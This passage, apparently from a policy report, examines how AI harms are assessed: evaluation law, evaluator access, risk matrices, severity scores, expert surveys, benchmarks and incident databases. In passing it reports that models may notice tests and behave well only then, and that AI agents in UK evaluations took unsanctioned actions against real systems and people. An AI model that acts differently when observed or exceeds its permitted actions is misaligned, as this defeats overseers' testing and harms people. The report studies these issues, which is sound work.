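Sixteen of the twenty jurisdictions have provisions in at least three of the four areas that the study compares, and eleven have provisions in all four. But only 22% of the provisions are in binding law. Of the twenty, only the EU imposes a binding duty on a model's developer to evaluate it, though a developer elsewhere that skipped its tests before release might still break other rules.

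Scope and response are also weak. Three quarters of the binding instruments do not define general-purpose AI, and almost every evaluation body in the sample lacks the power to act on its findings. If such a body discovers a dangerous ability, it can publish a warning but cannot make the developer respond. Prohibitions are nearly four times as likely to concern what someone does with a system as what the system can do, so according to the paper, enforcement comes only after harm occurs.

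The study is a working paper. It counts provisions, so a long, detailed duty may weigh no more than a short one. It also covers only general-purpose AI, and a country without a duty to evaluate models may still have strict rules for medical devices or hiring.

How much these countries could achieve by adding duties is debatable. Schwab and colleagues discuss the analyst Anton Leicht, who argues that states without leading developers have little influence over how companies build models and should concentrate on how people use them. The EU's wider influence may also be limited, partly because a developer can sell the same model everywhere and supply the full safety documents only to European customers. However, the safety measures in the EU's voluntary Code of Practice for general-purpose AI apply to the model itself, so a company that signs the code would have to pay for a separate version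 to follow weaker rules elsewhere.

### Who should supply the evidence

Developers have the best access to their own systems, and often the most expertise and money for testing. Some scholars therefore see self-assessment as the only realistic arrangement. The Knight First Amendment Institute essay reports this view but disputes it, accepting that developers' knowledge is necessary but objecting that firms lack independence, have little standing to decide what the public should tolerate, and tend to filter out unwelcome information through their ordinary routines. The screener's vendor, for instance, has a good commercial reason to test overall accuracy thoroughly and the gap between men and women only once.

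Independent evaluators have less to lose from a bad result, but they depend on the developer for access. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) reports that outside evaluators often get limited access to the model, limited information and little time. The EU's code calls for "appropriate" access but doesn't define the term. A developer could plausibly consider a week with the finished chatbot appropriate, while an evaluator might want a month and a version without safety filters.

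The case for giving outside evaluators deeper access to models is stronger when models can recognise tests. Apollo Research (2026), which evaluates models for dangerous behaviour, argues that outside evaluators now need "white-box" access, which lets them inspect what happens inside a model as well as what it writes. Apollo would benefit from a rule requiring this access, but its argument is sound. If a model may behave well because it has noticed the test, its answers alone are weak evidence.

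Developers have legitimate reasons to hesitate before giving evaluators wider access, which raises the chance that someone will steal a model or leak trade secrets. Evaluators also need to keep their test questions secret, because a developer could train its next model on them. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (Bucknall, Trager and Osborne, 2025) calls for arrangements that protect both sides. Auditors in other industries already review confidential records and publish conclusions that outsiders can use, so similar arrangements may be possible for AI.

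Key AI companies have since committed to giving outside evaluators access to their operations, according to Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026). Even with that access, an evaluator needs a specific question, enough cases and a threshold. An auditor with full access to the résumé screener but only 700 applications would get the same interval of 0.57 to 0.95.

Governments can, in principle, demand access that a private evaluator has to negotiate, but in practice their evaluators may be no better able to test a system thoroughly. IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness* lists the US government's testing centre, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, alongside Apollo Research and METR as lacking the time and access for rigorous tests. Testing before deployment can also cause some of the harm it is meant to prevent. Schwab and colleagues note that the UK's AI Security Institute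 recorded 19 events, over ten evaluation runs, in which AI agents took unsanctioned action against real systems and people.

The US government has power over AI model releases but has published few rules for using that power. A June 2026 executive order called for a voluntary framework under which the government would get access to top models up to 30 days before release. The order disclaims any licensing requirement. But on 12 June, the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. OpenAI initially limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026) describes the result as licensing in practice.

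Under this arrangement, the government can take a model off the market within days, a strong response that most of the twenty jurisdictions lack. The threshold for that response is much harder to find. The Information reported in *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (2026) that the administration was still refusing to release information about the framework in early November. Without that information, a developer cannot know in advance which test result would block a release, and the public cannot check whether the government treats two companies with the same result alike.

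## How is the severity of a harm graded without reliable numbers?

A company that finds several possible harms in a system can seldom fix them all before release, so it has to decide which are worst. Unlike deaths and money, humiliation and damage to democracy can't be counted in standard units, and records of AI incidents rarely give reliable figures for them. Many organisations therefore grade severity on an ordinal scale, which ranks harms as minor, serious or severe, for example. This works for putting harms in order, but the scale doesn't measure how far apart the ranks are, so arithmetic with them is unreliable.

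### Multiplying likelihood by severity

The usual method is a risk matrix. An assessor scores each harm's likelihood and severity, often from 1 to 5, multiplies the two scores, and deals with the harms with the highest products first. This resembles the sound calculation of weighting a risk's impact by its likelihood. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) note in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* that ISO 31000, an international standard for risk management, advises organisations to rank risks by that calculation.

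Suppose harm A has a likelihood of 4 and a severity of 2, so its product is 8. Harm B has a likelihood of 2 and a severity of 3, so its product is 6, and A ranks first. Now suppose the company relabels the third severity level as 5 and raises the labels above it to keep the levels in order. The harms haven't changed, but B's product is now 10, so B ranks first. Since the labels on an ordinal scale show only an order, both labellings are equally correct, and the company has no basis for preferring either ranking.

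Real quantities would show whether A or B is worse. If A costs one user in 100 about $50, the expected loss is $0.50 per user. If B costs one user in 10,000 about $20,000, the expected loss is $2 per user, so B is four times as bad. If B costs each victim only $2,000, its expected loss is $0.20 per user, and A is worse.

Without such quantities, the order of the levels is enough only for easy comparisons. A harm that is both more likely and more severe than another is worse under any labels. When one is more likely and the other more severe, the order doesn't determine which is worse, and an accurate matrix would leave the pair unranked. A company can at least try several sets of labels and check which rankings stay the same. This test takes little effort, and it also reveals weaknesses in more elaborate methods.

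### AI Harmonics

In September 2025, Vei and colleagues proposed a way to rank types of harm using only the order of severity levels. Their data are 816 annotations that experts wrote in March and April 2024 about incidents in the AIAAIC repository. Each annotation records a type of harm, such as "physical" or "reputational", and which of nine groups it affected.

The researchers ranked the nine groups instead of grading the severity of each incident. Artists and content creators rank lowest, businesses, workers and users rank higher, and vulnerable groups, government and the general public rank highest. The researchers call this order illustrative and let others replace it. Under it, harm to an artist always has the lowest severity, whether she lost one commission or her whole livelihood.

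The score, called AIH, adapts the Gini coefficient, a standard measure of income inequality. Let M be the number of groups and fⱼ the share of a harm type's annotations that concern the group ranked j. The researchers plot a curve that starts at zero. After the first k groups, its horizontal position is f₁ + … + fₖ and its height is k/M. AIH is the area under this curve, which works out as

AIH = Σ fⱼ(2j − 1) / 2M = (average rank − 0.5) / M

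An invented example with three groups makes the score easier to interpret.

| Harm type | Low-ranked group | Middle group | High-ranked group | Average rank | AIH |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 10% | 30% | 60% | 2.5 | 0.67 |
| Q | 0% | 100% | 0% | 2.0 | 0.50 |
| R | One third | One third | One third | 2.0 | 0.50 |
| S | 100% | 0% | 0% | 1.0 | 0.17 |

AIH measures how highly the victims rank on average, although Vei and colleagues describe it as a measure of concentration. Harm Q falls entirely on one group and harm R falls evenly on all three, yet they get the same score. Harm S gets the lowest score even though it is as concentrated as a harm can be.

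To validate AIH, the researchers compare it with the Criticality Index, a measure from cyber-risk research. The index averages the cumulative shares, which amounts to (average rank − 1) / (M − 1), with ranks counted from the most severe level down. For P, it is 0.75. The two scores agree closely on the real data, but this is not independent evidence for AIH, because AIH always equals the index multiplied by (M − 1)/M, plus 1/(2M).

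On the AIAAIC data, political and economic harm scores 0.85, physical and psychological harm each score 0.73, and financial and business harm scores lowest, at 0.51. Vei and colleagues conclude that political and physical harms are the most concentrated and need urgent attention, although the case for psychological harm is almost as strong.

A score of 0.85 means an average rank of about 8.2 out of 9, between government and the general public. Political harms fall on those two groups almost by definition, so the result follows largely from the decision to rank them highest.

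The robustness checks support this reading. When the researchers randomly swapped neighbouring groups up to five times, the ranking of harm types hardly changed, with rank correlations to the original of at least 0.98. When they randomly deleted up to 80% of the annotations, the highest and lowest types kept their positions. But when they considered every possible order of the groups, the score for political harm ranged from 0.13 to 0.86, and the illustrative order puts it near the top of that range. Random deletion is also an easy test to pass, because real incident records have systematic gaps, such as harms that no newspaper reported.

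AIH avoids the relabelling problem only by fixing the labels at 1, 2, 3 and so on. Averaging these ranks still treats every step between them as equal. A harm type that falls half on the low-ranked group and half on the high-ranked one would score 0.50, the same as Q. That tie is wrong if harm to the high-ranked group is much worse than harm to the other two.

Even a better measure of concentration would not measure urgency. AIH uses shares, so a type of harm with five annotations can tie with one that has 500. Harms to human rights and civil liberties had the highest counts in the data, including 40 annotations for vulnerable groups and 39 for users, but they rank joint sixth of nine. Urgency also depends on how badly each victim is hurt, how fast the harm is spreading and whether anyone can prevent it, and AIH includes none of these. If affected people agreed on the order of the groups,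 the score could help an organisation decide whom to consult about a type of harm, but it seems a poor guide to what to fix first.

### When people grade the same incident differently

Vei and colleagues prefer ranks to numbers partly because people disagree about severity. They cite research in which curators of the AI Incident Database often rated the severity of the same incident differently because information was incomplete. They argue that annotators may still reliably agree that a financial loss is worse than a minor inconvenience but less bad than bodily harm. That is plausible for typical cases, but most people would rather break a finger than lose their life savings.

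Suppose a chatbot leaks a teenager's private messages to her classmates, and five annotators grade the harm as 2, 2, 3, 4 and 4 on a five-point scale. The average is 3, a grade that only one of them chose. Following up to get more facts would help if they disagree because the report doesn't mention that she later changed schools, but not if they disagree about how much humiliation matters. In that case, the organisation would do better to publish all five grades than the average.

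Two careful annotators could agree on every fact of the leak and still grade it differently because their values differ. Khan and Prithula rank eleven categories of harm, by their own judgement, from the hardest to undo (environmental) to the easiest (financial). In their reading, how hard a harm is to undo matters a great deal to utilitarians, who count lasting suffering, but little in rights-based ethics, under which a violation is wrong even if someone later repairs the damage.

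### Weighting results by harm band

Another approach is to grade the use of a system instead of each incident. Mekky, El Herraoui and colleagues (2025), in *HALF*, apply this to tests of fairness in language models. They sort nine uses into three bands according to whether people can reverse the harm, how quickly it follows and whether it falls on vulnerable people:

- Severe, with a weight of 3: medical decisions, legal judgment, recruitment and mental health.
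- Moderate, with a weight of 2: education, recommendations and translation.
- Mild, with a weight of 1: news summaries and general chatbots.

The researchers tested eight models from 2024 and 2025 on 12 datasets, mostly by changing details of a person's identity and checking whether the output changed. For recruitment, they paired 500 résumés with job descriptions and wrote seven versions of each résumé, one neutral and six that began with a phrase such as "Arab female software engineer". Adding such a phrase reversed the decision in 9.1% of cases for Anthropic's Claude 4 Sonnet and 37% for Meta's small LLaMA 1B.

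To put such different measures on one scale, the researchers calculate how many standard deviations (z) each model is from the average of the eight. Where a lower result is better, the fairness score is s = 1 / (1 + eᶻ). An average model gets 0.5, and a model one standard deviation better than average gets 0.73. The overall score is

HALF = 100 × Σ(w × s) / Σw

where w is the weight of each dataset's band.

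Claude 4 came first with 60.7, followed by OpenAI's o4-mini with 58.5. No model was fair across all uses. The reasoning model o4-mini averaged 64.3 in the severe band, compared with 53.9 for the other three closed models, but it scored lower than they did in the moderate band, 48.3 to 61.0. Larger LLaMA models were no fairer than smaller ones in the severe band. High accuracy did not guarantee a good score. DeepSeek-V3 answered 77.5% of one set of medical questions correctly, but its accuracy fell an average of 14.4 points when the questions contained misleading cues.

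That last test measures resistance to bad reasoning, not the treatment of different groups, yet it has the highest weight in the fairness score. The legal scores are also odd, because the three LLaMA models were rated the fairest, at 0.75 to 0.78, but none scored above 26 out of 100 for accuracy. A model that gets nearly everything wrong can easily have similar error rates across groups.

Mekky and colleagues report that the weights change the ranking substantially. However, their unweighted scores do not match the plain averages of the 12 results they list. They give Claude 4 an unweighted score of 76.3, but its plain average is about 61. Compared with a ranking by plain averages, the weights only swap two pairs of neighbouring models. This is unsurprising, because half the datasets are in the severe band, so the weights only raise that band's share of the average from 50% to 67%.

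The weights also show only the order of the severity bands, not how far apart they are. If the severe band had a weight of 10 and the others stayed at 2 and 1, the order would be the same, but o4-mini would overtake Claude 4 by about 62 to 60. The researchers acknowledge that the weights express value judgements and invite users to change them. A hospital could reasonably ignore the overall score and look only at the medical results.

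No version of the score can serve as a release threshold, because each version compares a model with the seven others in the test. Adding a ninth model would change every model's score, and if all eight were dangerously unfair, the least unfair would still score well.

### Asking 272 experts

Some harms have hardly any recorded incidents or test results, so researchers ask experts to judge how severe they are. In a Delphi study, a panel answers the same questions in several rounds. Between rounds, the experts see one another's anonymous answers and reasons and can revise their own. Saeri and colleagues ran a three-round Delphi study between September and November 2025 with 272 experts from 37 countries, and 214 of the experts completed all three rounds.

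The panel considered the 24 risk subdomains of the MIT AI Risk Repository, and each expert rated severity only for risks in their own field. For each risk, the expert divided 100 percentage points among five levels, from negligible to catastrophic, according to how much harm they expected by September 2030. A catastrophe meant, for example, more than a million deaths, losses of more than $100 billion or the global collapse of democracy. The experts did this once for a business-as-usual future and once for a future with "pragmatic" safety measures.

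Under business as usual, the panel's average estimate of the chance of catastrophe was at least 10% for 18 of the 24 risks. These five risks had the highest average severity:

| Risk | Average severity (1 to 5) | Average chance of catastrophe | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% | 16.9–26.4% |
| Competitive dynamics | 3.49 | 16.6% | 12.0–21.6% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% | 15.1–27.5% |
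| Power centralisation | 3.47 | 18.0% | 12.1–24.8% |
| False information | 3.44 | 12.8% | 8.9–18.1% |

With pragmatic measures, every risk still had at least a 5% chance of catastrophe, and five stayed above 10%. One of those five was environmental harm, in which only 34 panel members claimed expertise.

The average severity has the same flaw as the risk matrix. On the panel's scale, a minor financial loss is $10,000 to $1 million, a substantial one is up to $100 million and a severe one is up to $10 billion. Each step multiplies the upper limit by 100 but adds only one point to the score. Suppose one risk is certain to cause minor harm, which gives an average of 2. Another has a 10% chance of catastrophe and is otherwise negligible, which gives 0.1 × 5 + 0.9 × 1, or 1.4. The first ranks higher, although it costs at most $1 million and the second has an expected cost of at least $1 billion.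 The chance of catastrophe is the better column to use because it doesn't depend on how the levels are numbered, but it leaves out all lesser harm.

The intervals describe uncertainty about the panel's average, not how much individual experts disagreed. According to Saeri and colleagues, the experts mostly agreed on a middling level of expected harm but differed sharply on how likely a catastrophe was, particularly for risks with no historical record. Each expert on the full panel chose three top concerns, and only 26.8% chose the most popular one, weapons and cyberattacks. Overreliance on AI ranked eighth by votes but 20th by severity, perhaps partly because only specialists had rated its severity.

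These percentages are best read as this panel's beliefs, and the researchers say they are not calibrated real-world frequencies. People who volunteer for a survey on AI risk may be unusually worried about it, and specialists tend to give extreme outcomes higher probabilities than skilled general forecasters do. Forecasting tournaments have produced estimates of 0.01% to 0.35% by 2030, but these are for much larger catastrophes, such as 800 million deaths.

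No one can combine the risks into one overall probability either, because they overlap heavily, and one AI-assisted attack could count under several of them. If 18 risks each had an independent 10% chance of catastrophe, the chance of at least one would be 1 − 0.9¹⁸, or 85%. Given the overlap, the panel's answers are compatible with any overall chance of catastrophe from about 22% upwards.

A government could reasonably use the study to decide which risks to investigate first. Saeri and colleagues go further and argue that a 10% chance of catastrophe would be intolerable under many risk frameworks, such as those for dams. That comparison depends on the accuracy of the 10% estimate, which can't be checked against past failures the way engineers' estimates for dams can.

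### Testing confidence against outcomes

An assessor's stated confidence is calibrated if it matches how often the assessor turns out to be right. *The AI Evaluability Gap* (Srivastava and Sah, 2026) calls producing calibrated confidence statements the most underdeveloped part of AI governance. In its hypothetical example, two organisations both say they are 95% confident that their AI systems are operating safely. One is right about 95% of the time and the other 65%. Anyone who read only their reports would trust both equally.

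To test this, someone collects all the statements an assessor made with 95% confidence and counts how many came true. In 20 such statements, the first organisation would be wrong about once and the second about seven times, so a small record is enough to reveal serious overconfidence. A reviewer needs far more statements, nearly 200, to tell an assessor who is right 95% of the time from one who is right 90% of the time.

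A scoring rule can combine statements made with different levels of confidence. A common choice is the Brier score, which is the average of (p − o)², where p is the stated probability and o is 1 if the statement came true and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. The first organisation would score about 0.05 and the second about 0.32. If the second had said 65% each time, it would have scored 0.23, so assessors get better scores when they admit how little they know.

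Srivastava and Sah make a conceptual argument without data, and part of it is hard to apply. They define confidence as the degree to which the evidence justifies a decision, not as a probability about the world. Outcomes are an imperfect check on confidence in this sense, because a decision can turn out well or badly whether or not it was justified. It would be simpler to score plain predictions, such as "fewer than five patients in 10,000 will receive a wrong dose this year".

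This works well for common harms that appear quickly but can do little for catastrophes. When the Delphi panel's five years end in 2030, researchers will have only 24 outcomes to compare with its estimates, many of them related. They could test the same experts on nearer questions, such as the number of AI frauds reported next quarter, but someone who predicts fraud well may still predict catastrophes poorly.

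Calibration also applies only to the likelihood of a harm. A hospital can check whether its assessors correctly predicted the number of wrong doses, but nothing that happens later will show whether they were right to grade a patient's humiliation as worse than a $500 bill.

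## Does starting from harms make assessment more precise?

Nobody seems to have directly tested whether starting from harms makes assessment more precise. A direct test would have two teams assess the same systems before release, one starting from a list of harms and the other from principles such as fairness, and compare how well their assessments predicted what went wrong. The existing evidence is indirect, and it supports a different answer for each meaning of precision: a definite claim, a known frequency and a decisive threshold.

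### A definite claim

The best evidence comes from the review by Rismani and colleagues, who also supplied the chain from component to harm used in the loan example. They searched two large libraries of computing papers for ways to measure whether a system meets any of 11 ethical principles. They kept 257 of about 1,600 papers, and those 257 contained 791 measures. For each measure, they recorded which part of the system it applies to, which hazard it could reveal and which of Shelby and colleagues' five types of harm could follow.

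These measures came from research on principles, so the review is not a trial of harm-based assessment. It shows what a harm-based framework has to work with. About 90% of the measures serve just four principles: fairness, transparency, privacy and trust. Fairness alone accounts for 46.4%. The model is the object of 57.3% of the measures and its output of 42.6%, while 25.4% look at how people interact with the output. (One measure can examine several parts.)

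Sorting the same measures by harm reveals gaps that sorting them by principle does not. All five types of harm have some measures, from 231 for interpersonal harm down to 53 for quality of service. But no measure covers technology-facilitated violence, a subtype of interpersonal harm. All 205 measures of societal harm concern information or the environment, and none covers harm to culture, politics or people's economic position. An assessor who ticked off fairness, transparency, privacy and trust would have no reason to notice these gaps. A list of harms at least lets the assessor see which measures are missing.

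The main search ended in August 2023, and the review concentrates on systems built for one use. The lead author assigned most of the labels, so the counts partly reflect one person's judgment.

Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* Many of these benchmarks start from a harm, such as toxic text. The review found that 170 (81%) test only for risks their designers had already defined, and that two look for entirely unforeseen risks. Earlier studies reviewed in *Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments* (2026) found that safety benchmarks also disagree substantially with one another.

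### Asking people what harm they expect

Tantalaki, Vei and Vakali (2025), in *ECHO*, offer a way to make definite claims before anyone has built a system. They took five kinds of bias that can enter an AI system, such as training data that leaves out some groups or staff relying on a tool in a setting it wasn't designed for. With ChatGPT-4, they wrote short scenarios that put each bias into a diagnosis or hiring system and asked how it might harm a patient or applicant, their social group, the developer or the organisation.

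The respondents were 251 students, mostly in computer science. After a one-hour lecture, each read two scenarios and chose up to two harms per question from a list based on Shelby and colleagues' taxonomy. ChatGPT-4 answered the same questions, and the researchers pooled its answers with the students'.

Between 47% and 80% of respondents, depending on the bias, expected patients' health or well-being to suffer. For job applicants, the usual answer was a lost opportunity. These answers seem to depend more on the setting than on the bias, since worse health was the most common answer for patients, or tied for most common, whichever bias the scenario described. Developers already know that a diagnostic tool can harm patients' health, and these answers give them little help in deciding which bias to fix first.

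The statistical evidence is also weak. The researchers tested eight combinations of setting and affected party to see whether the expected harms differed between biases. The differences were significant at the usual 5% level for one combination, groups of patients in diagnosis, and at the 10% level for four more. Within those five, the researchers picked out 23 pairings of a bias with a harm that respondents chose unusually often. But there were 205 possible pairings, and about ten would pass the cut-off by chance. The third-strongest pairing, between unrepresentative hiring data and violence against the tool's developers, was chosen by 12% of the respondents to one scenario, probably two people. The researchers acknowledge that some respondents chose violence when a scenario contained none.

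An expected harm is best treated as a hypothesis that a group of people finds plausible and a tester can then check. Tantalaki and colleagues state that their results are perceptions and do not show that a bias causes a harm. The results also don't show how often a harm would happen, or that a harm nobody picked is unlikely. Most respondents were aged 18 to 25, and patients or recruiters might well have answered differently. The researchers left out societal harms because these are hard to trace to one design decision, so the method doesn't cover several of the harms that also lack measures.

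### A known frequency

Knowing which harm to look for doesn't reveal how often it occurs. Rismani and colleagues found no case where anyone had traced a measurement of one component to a harm that users later suffered. A typical measure, the HONEST score, is the share of a model's sentence completions that contain offensive language. It doesn't measure how many people read those completions or what happened to the people who did.

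Safety benchmarks have the same weakness. Of the 210 that Yu and colleagues reviewed, 79% rely mainly or entirely on the share of answers that pass or fail. The researchers suggest multiplying the failure rate by how often people make that kind of request. In one benchmark, Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku refused 97.8% of requests about self-harm and 95.1% of hateful ones. In a public collection of chats, 0.05% of requests were about self-harm and 0.14% were hateful. Multiplying gives about 11 self-harm failures and 69 hate failures per million requests, so the hate failures are about six times as common even though the refusal rates look similar. This assumes that the model refuses real requests as often as it refuses the benchmark's.

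An assessor who starts from the harm can carry the calculation further. Suppose the harm is money that a company loses because its chatbot reproduces copyrighted text. Yu and colleagues estimate each step for a medium-sized platform:

- 3.6 million queries a year
- 1% of them attempts to get round the safeguards
- a failure rate of 0.6% on those attempts
- legal action after 0.2% of the failures
- average damages of $31,591

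Multiplying these gives an expected loss of about $14,000 a year. One unreliable input can make this estimate badly wrong. If 2% of failures led to legal action, the expected loss would be $140,000. Still, assessors can use the calculation to decide which number to find out next, which they can't do with a benchmark score. The method works here because courts keep records of damages, but it can't be applied in the same way to how often chatbots humiliate people, which courts don't record.

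For systems already in use, *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) requires assessors to state the exposure as part of the question. One question is how many times a chatbot encouraged self-harm, or failed to discourage it, in conversations where Americans sought its support about suicidal thoughts or self-harm. These failures rose from an estimated 2.4 million in 2024 to 4 million in 2025, but the conversations tripled from 4 million to 12 million, so the failure rate fell from 60% to 33%. The number of failures alone would have suggested that chatbots were getting worse.

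Those totals are rough and probably too high, because the researchers applied OpenAI's figures to every chatbot, and OpenAI measured its failure rates on conversations it described as challenging. The fall in the rate is more believable than its level, but after allowing for uncertainty, the researchers give only a 59% chance that use rose while the rate fell. Starting from a harm therefore helps an assessor identify the right fraction to estimate, but someone still has to find the data to estimate it.

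### A decisive threshold

Only 213 of the 791 measures (26.9%) came with a criterion for interpreting the result, and few of the papers that gave one discussed where to set the threshold. Most of the criteria require equal results for different groups. Real systems rarely achieve exact equality, so people use rules of thumb such as the 80% rule. Some criteria are too vague to apply, such as the advice that a good explanation should be "sparse".

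A list of harms should help here, because a manager or a judge can say how many qualified women the software may reject but mostly can't say what the ratio should be. Someone still has to set that limit, though, and the people who name a harm usually don't. Of the 210 safety benchmarks, 36 distinguish more severe harms from less severe ones, and 14 of those give a principled reason for their severity grades.

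Governments also tend to name risks without describing specific measures against them. In *Mapping U.S. Federal AI Governance Against Sector Vulnerability*, Hung, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) checked 684 US federal documents on AI, from January 2020 to January 2026, against the 24 risks in the MIT repository and 14 sectors of the economy. They counted how many documents mention each risk and how many of those describe specific measures against it, typically in a paragraph or more.

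| Risk | Documents that mention it | Of those, with detailed measures |
|---|---|---|
| Security weaknesses in AI systems | 332 | 73 (22%) |
| Governance failure | 267 | 107 (40%) |
| Competitive dynamics | 251 | 41 (16%) |
| Unfair discrimination | 87 | 37 (43%) |
| Toxic content | 38 | 17 (45%) |
| Environmental harm | 38 | 2 (5%) |
| Devaluation of human effort | 16 | 0 |
| Risks from several AI systems interacting | 9 | 1 (11%) |

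Toxic content has the highest share of documents that cover it in detail, but that share is below half. A paragraph of procedures may not include a threshold, so the share of documents that specify which result should stop a release is probably much lower.

Coverage of sectors doesn't follow expert concern. Saeri and colleagues' Delphi panel gave finance the top vulnerability rating for 17 of the 24 risks, but for each of the seven groups of risk, fewer than 30% of the documents mention finance. Health care shows a similar gap. Hung and colleagues also report that only 20% of the documents on fraud mention finance, but their appendix swaps the definitions of fraud and cyberattacks, so it is unclear which risk that figure describes.

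The mapping shows that a risk can appear in hundreds of official documents without most of them explaining what anyone should do about it. It doesn't prove that banks and hospitals escape regulation, because the collection leaves out general laws, which cover both heavily. The collection also counts a bill that never passed the same as an executive order, and a language model did the classifying after a trial on six documents.

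### The objection that harms emerge

All of this assumes that a list can contain the harms that matter, but *From Linear Risk to Emergent Harm* argues that it can't. A hypothetical navigation app illustrates the argument.

A navigation app sends a driver down a side street past a school, which saves four minutes and hurts nobody. If it sends 2,000 drivers the same way every morning, the street becomes dangerous. Each route is correct, so a test that grades one route at a time would pass them all. *From Educational Analytics to AI Governance* (Paz, 2025) describes this kind of harm as a property of the configuration and not of its parts.

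Next, people react. Parents decide that the street is too dangerous for walking and start driving their children to school, which adds more cars. The city bars the app from using the street, and the app reroutes traffic to the next one. Companies can respond to AI rules similarly, for example by splitting a product into modules that each fall outside a high-risk category. The harm then moves to where nobody measures it, while the company is still recorded as fully compliant. Some effects, such as families moving away, also appear late and are hard to reverse.

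On this argument, nobody can list such harms in advance, even with finer categories and better data, because the harms don't exist until the system, its users and its regulators have reacted to one another.

Neither paper offers data on AI. Paz's evidence comes from engineering students, who could end up dropping out after a teachers' strike when a rigid curriculum left them no way to catch up. Better support comes from a study of real incidents, *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice*, in which Jiao, Chen and colleagues (2026) discuss a fourteen-year-old boy who died by suicide after months of conversation with a Character.AI persona. They point out that such a relationship can end in harm without any single reply crossing a safety threshold. Most benchmarks would miss this, because 68% of those that Yu and colleagues reviewed test one isolated exchange at a time.

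The objection is right about how a harm comes about but less convincing about the harm itself. A child hit by a car has suffered a physical injury, which nearly every general list of harms includes. Nobody foresaw how an app would cause it. A list of harms can therefore cover unforeseen cases that a list of hazards would miss, but a tester still needs to know which hazards to look for.

### Working back from the harm

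In system safety, engineers start from the injury and ask which states of the whole system would make it likely, who would notice and who could act. For a navigation app, the hazard might be more than 300 cars an hour outside any school at opening time. The city would count cars, and the company would reroute drivers when the count passed the limit. Nobody would have to predict why the cars came, and the same limit would apply if the app sent them past another school.

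This kind of analysis can also catch ordinary errors that have serious consequences. Jiao and colleagues describe a weapons detector at a school near Baltimore that mistook a student's bag of chips for a gun, after which armed police handcuffed the student. Any detector makes false alarms, but this one led to harm because the procedure didn't require anyone to confirm the alarm before an armed response. Someone reviewing the procedure could have found that gap before the school switched the system on.

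*From Linear Risk to Emergent Harm* is closer to this reply than its criticism suggests, because it keeps risk assessment. It recommends that regulators also map how the people and organisations involved affect one another, and simulate a rule before adopting it. A simulation with thousands of drivers might well have revealed the crowded side street. But few existing measures support this kind of mapping and simulation. Of the whole-system measures that Rismani and colleagues found, most record energy use or emissions, and almost none take time into account, apart from those in a few environmental papers. Working back from a harm also requires someone to have thought of it.

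### Revising the list from incident reports

Another reply is to revise the list of harms using reported incidents. Jiao and colleagues coded 1,331 public reports of AI incidents involving children, using categories from general taxonomies. The broad categories mostly fit, but the researchers had to add specific types that the general taxonomies did not cover, including sexualisation, compulsive use and over-reliance. In one case, students in Spain used an app to make fake nude images of their classmates. The girls had never used the app, so an assessor who listed only harms to users would have missed the harm to them.

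The incidents also suggest that researchers are measuring the wrong part of the system. Most of the 791 measures assess the model, but the reported harms occurred most often alongside problems of setting, governance and misuse, and less often alongside model defects. This finding is tentative because agreement between coders on the type of failure was 0.67 on Krippendorff's alpha, the lowest value that supports provisional conclusions. Agreement on the category of harm was 0.73.

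Incident databases are a biased check, however. Mengesha and colleagues describe six filters between a harm and its record. Someone must detect the harm, attribute it to AI, record it and report it, and then the report must reach the database and be judged within scope. The losses multiply across filters, so if a shocking chatbot answer in English had a 90% chance of passing each one and an unfair credit score in a poor district had a 30% chance, the database would record 53% of the chatbot answers and 0.07% of the credit scores. If the two harms were equally common, it would hold 729 chatbot reports for every credit score report.

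*Whose Risks Count?* (2026) adds that databases built on media coverage over-represent large companies. The bias can also change over time. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) notes that public interest in AI increases reporting, while incidents that have become routine are reported less. It suggests that under-reporting is probably much the larger effect. A fall in reported incidents could therefore mean that systems have become safer or that journalists have lost interest.

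Aviation is the usual model for learning from accidents, but its records have gaps too. According to *The FlightFinder Occurrence Corpus* (2026), investigators had published a final report for only 57% of 269 commercial accidents from 2018 to 2023. However, aviation has a mature system for reporting near-misses confidentially. *Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems* (2026) recommends near-miss logs, along with deployers' audit data, as a source of the denominators that public databases lack. A hospital that logged every wrong dose a nurse caught in time would not have to wait for a patient to be hurt to estimate how often its software fails.

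One incident report of a new harm is therefore enough to show that a list is incomplete and add an entry. A lack of reports is poor evidence that the list is complete, because a missing harm may have failed to pass the filters. Mengesha and colleagues also say that their method will not identify emergent ways of causing harm, since an analyst has to define a harm before counting it.

### Using the list as a prompt

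The remaining reply is to treat the list as incomplete. Assessors can use each entry to ask the people affected what else could go wrong, as in context specification. ECHO missed this benefit because its respondents chose from a fixed menu, so a patient who foresaw an unlisted harm would have had nowhere to write it down.

Benchmark designers could also state what they leave out, which only 34% of those in Yu and colleagues' review do. That wouldn't find new harms, but it would stop a buyer from assuming that a good score covers what the benchmark didn't test.

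Open-ended enquiry is harder to enforce than testing against a list. A regulator can check whether a vendor tested for ten named harms, but not whether it looked hard for an eleventh, and a vendor in a hurry has an incentive not to. Open-ended enquiry also makes results harder to compare, because two teams will ask different questions. A sensible compromise would be to fix the list for testing and separately require a set amount of open searching, with a record of who searched, for how long and what they found. Any new harms would go on the list for the next version, and the old entries would stay the same so that assessors could still compare releases.

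## What is hard to measure in medicine and self-driving cars?

For a medical tool or a self-driving car, a list of harms can start with injury and death. People can count both, which avoids much of the difficulty of defining constructs and grading severity. It is still hard to predict before release how many people a system will injure. Fatal crashes are so rare that a test fleet can't cover enough miles to measure their rate. In medicine, the injury may appear weeks later in someone who was already ill, and people may not connect it to the software.

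### Test calls from clinicians

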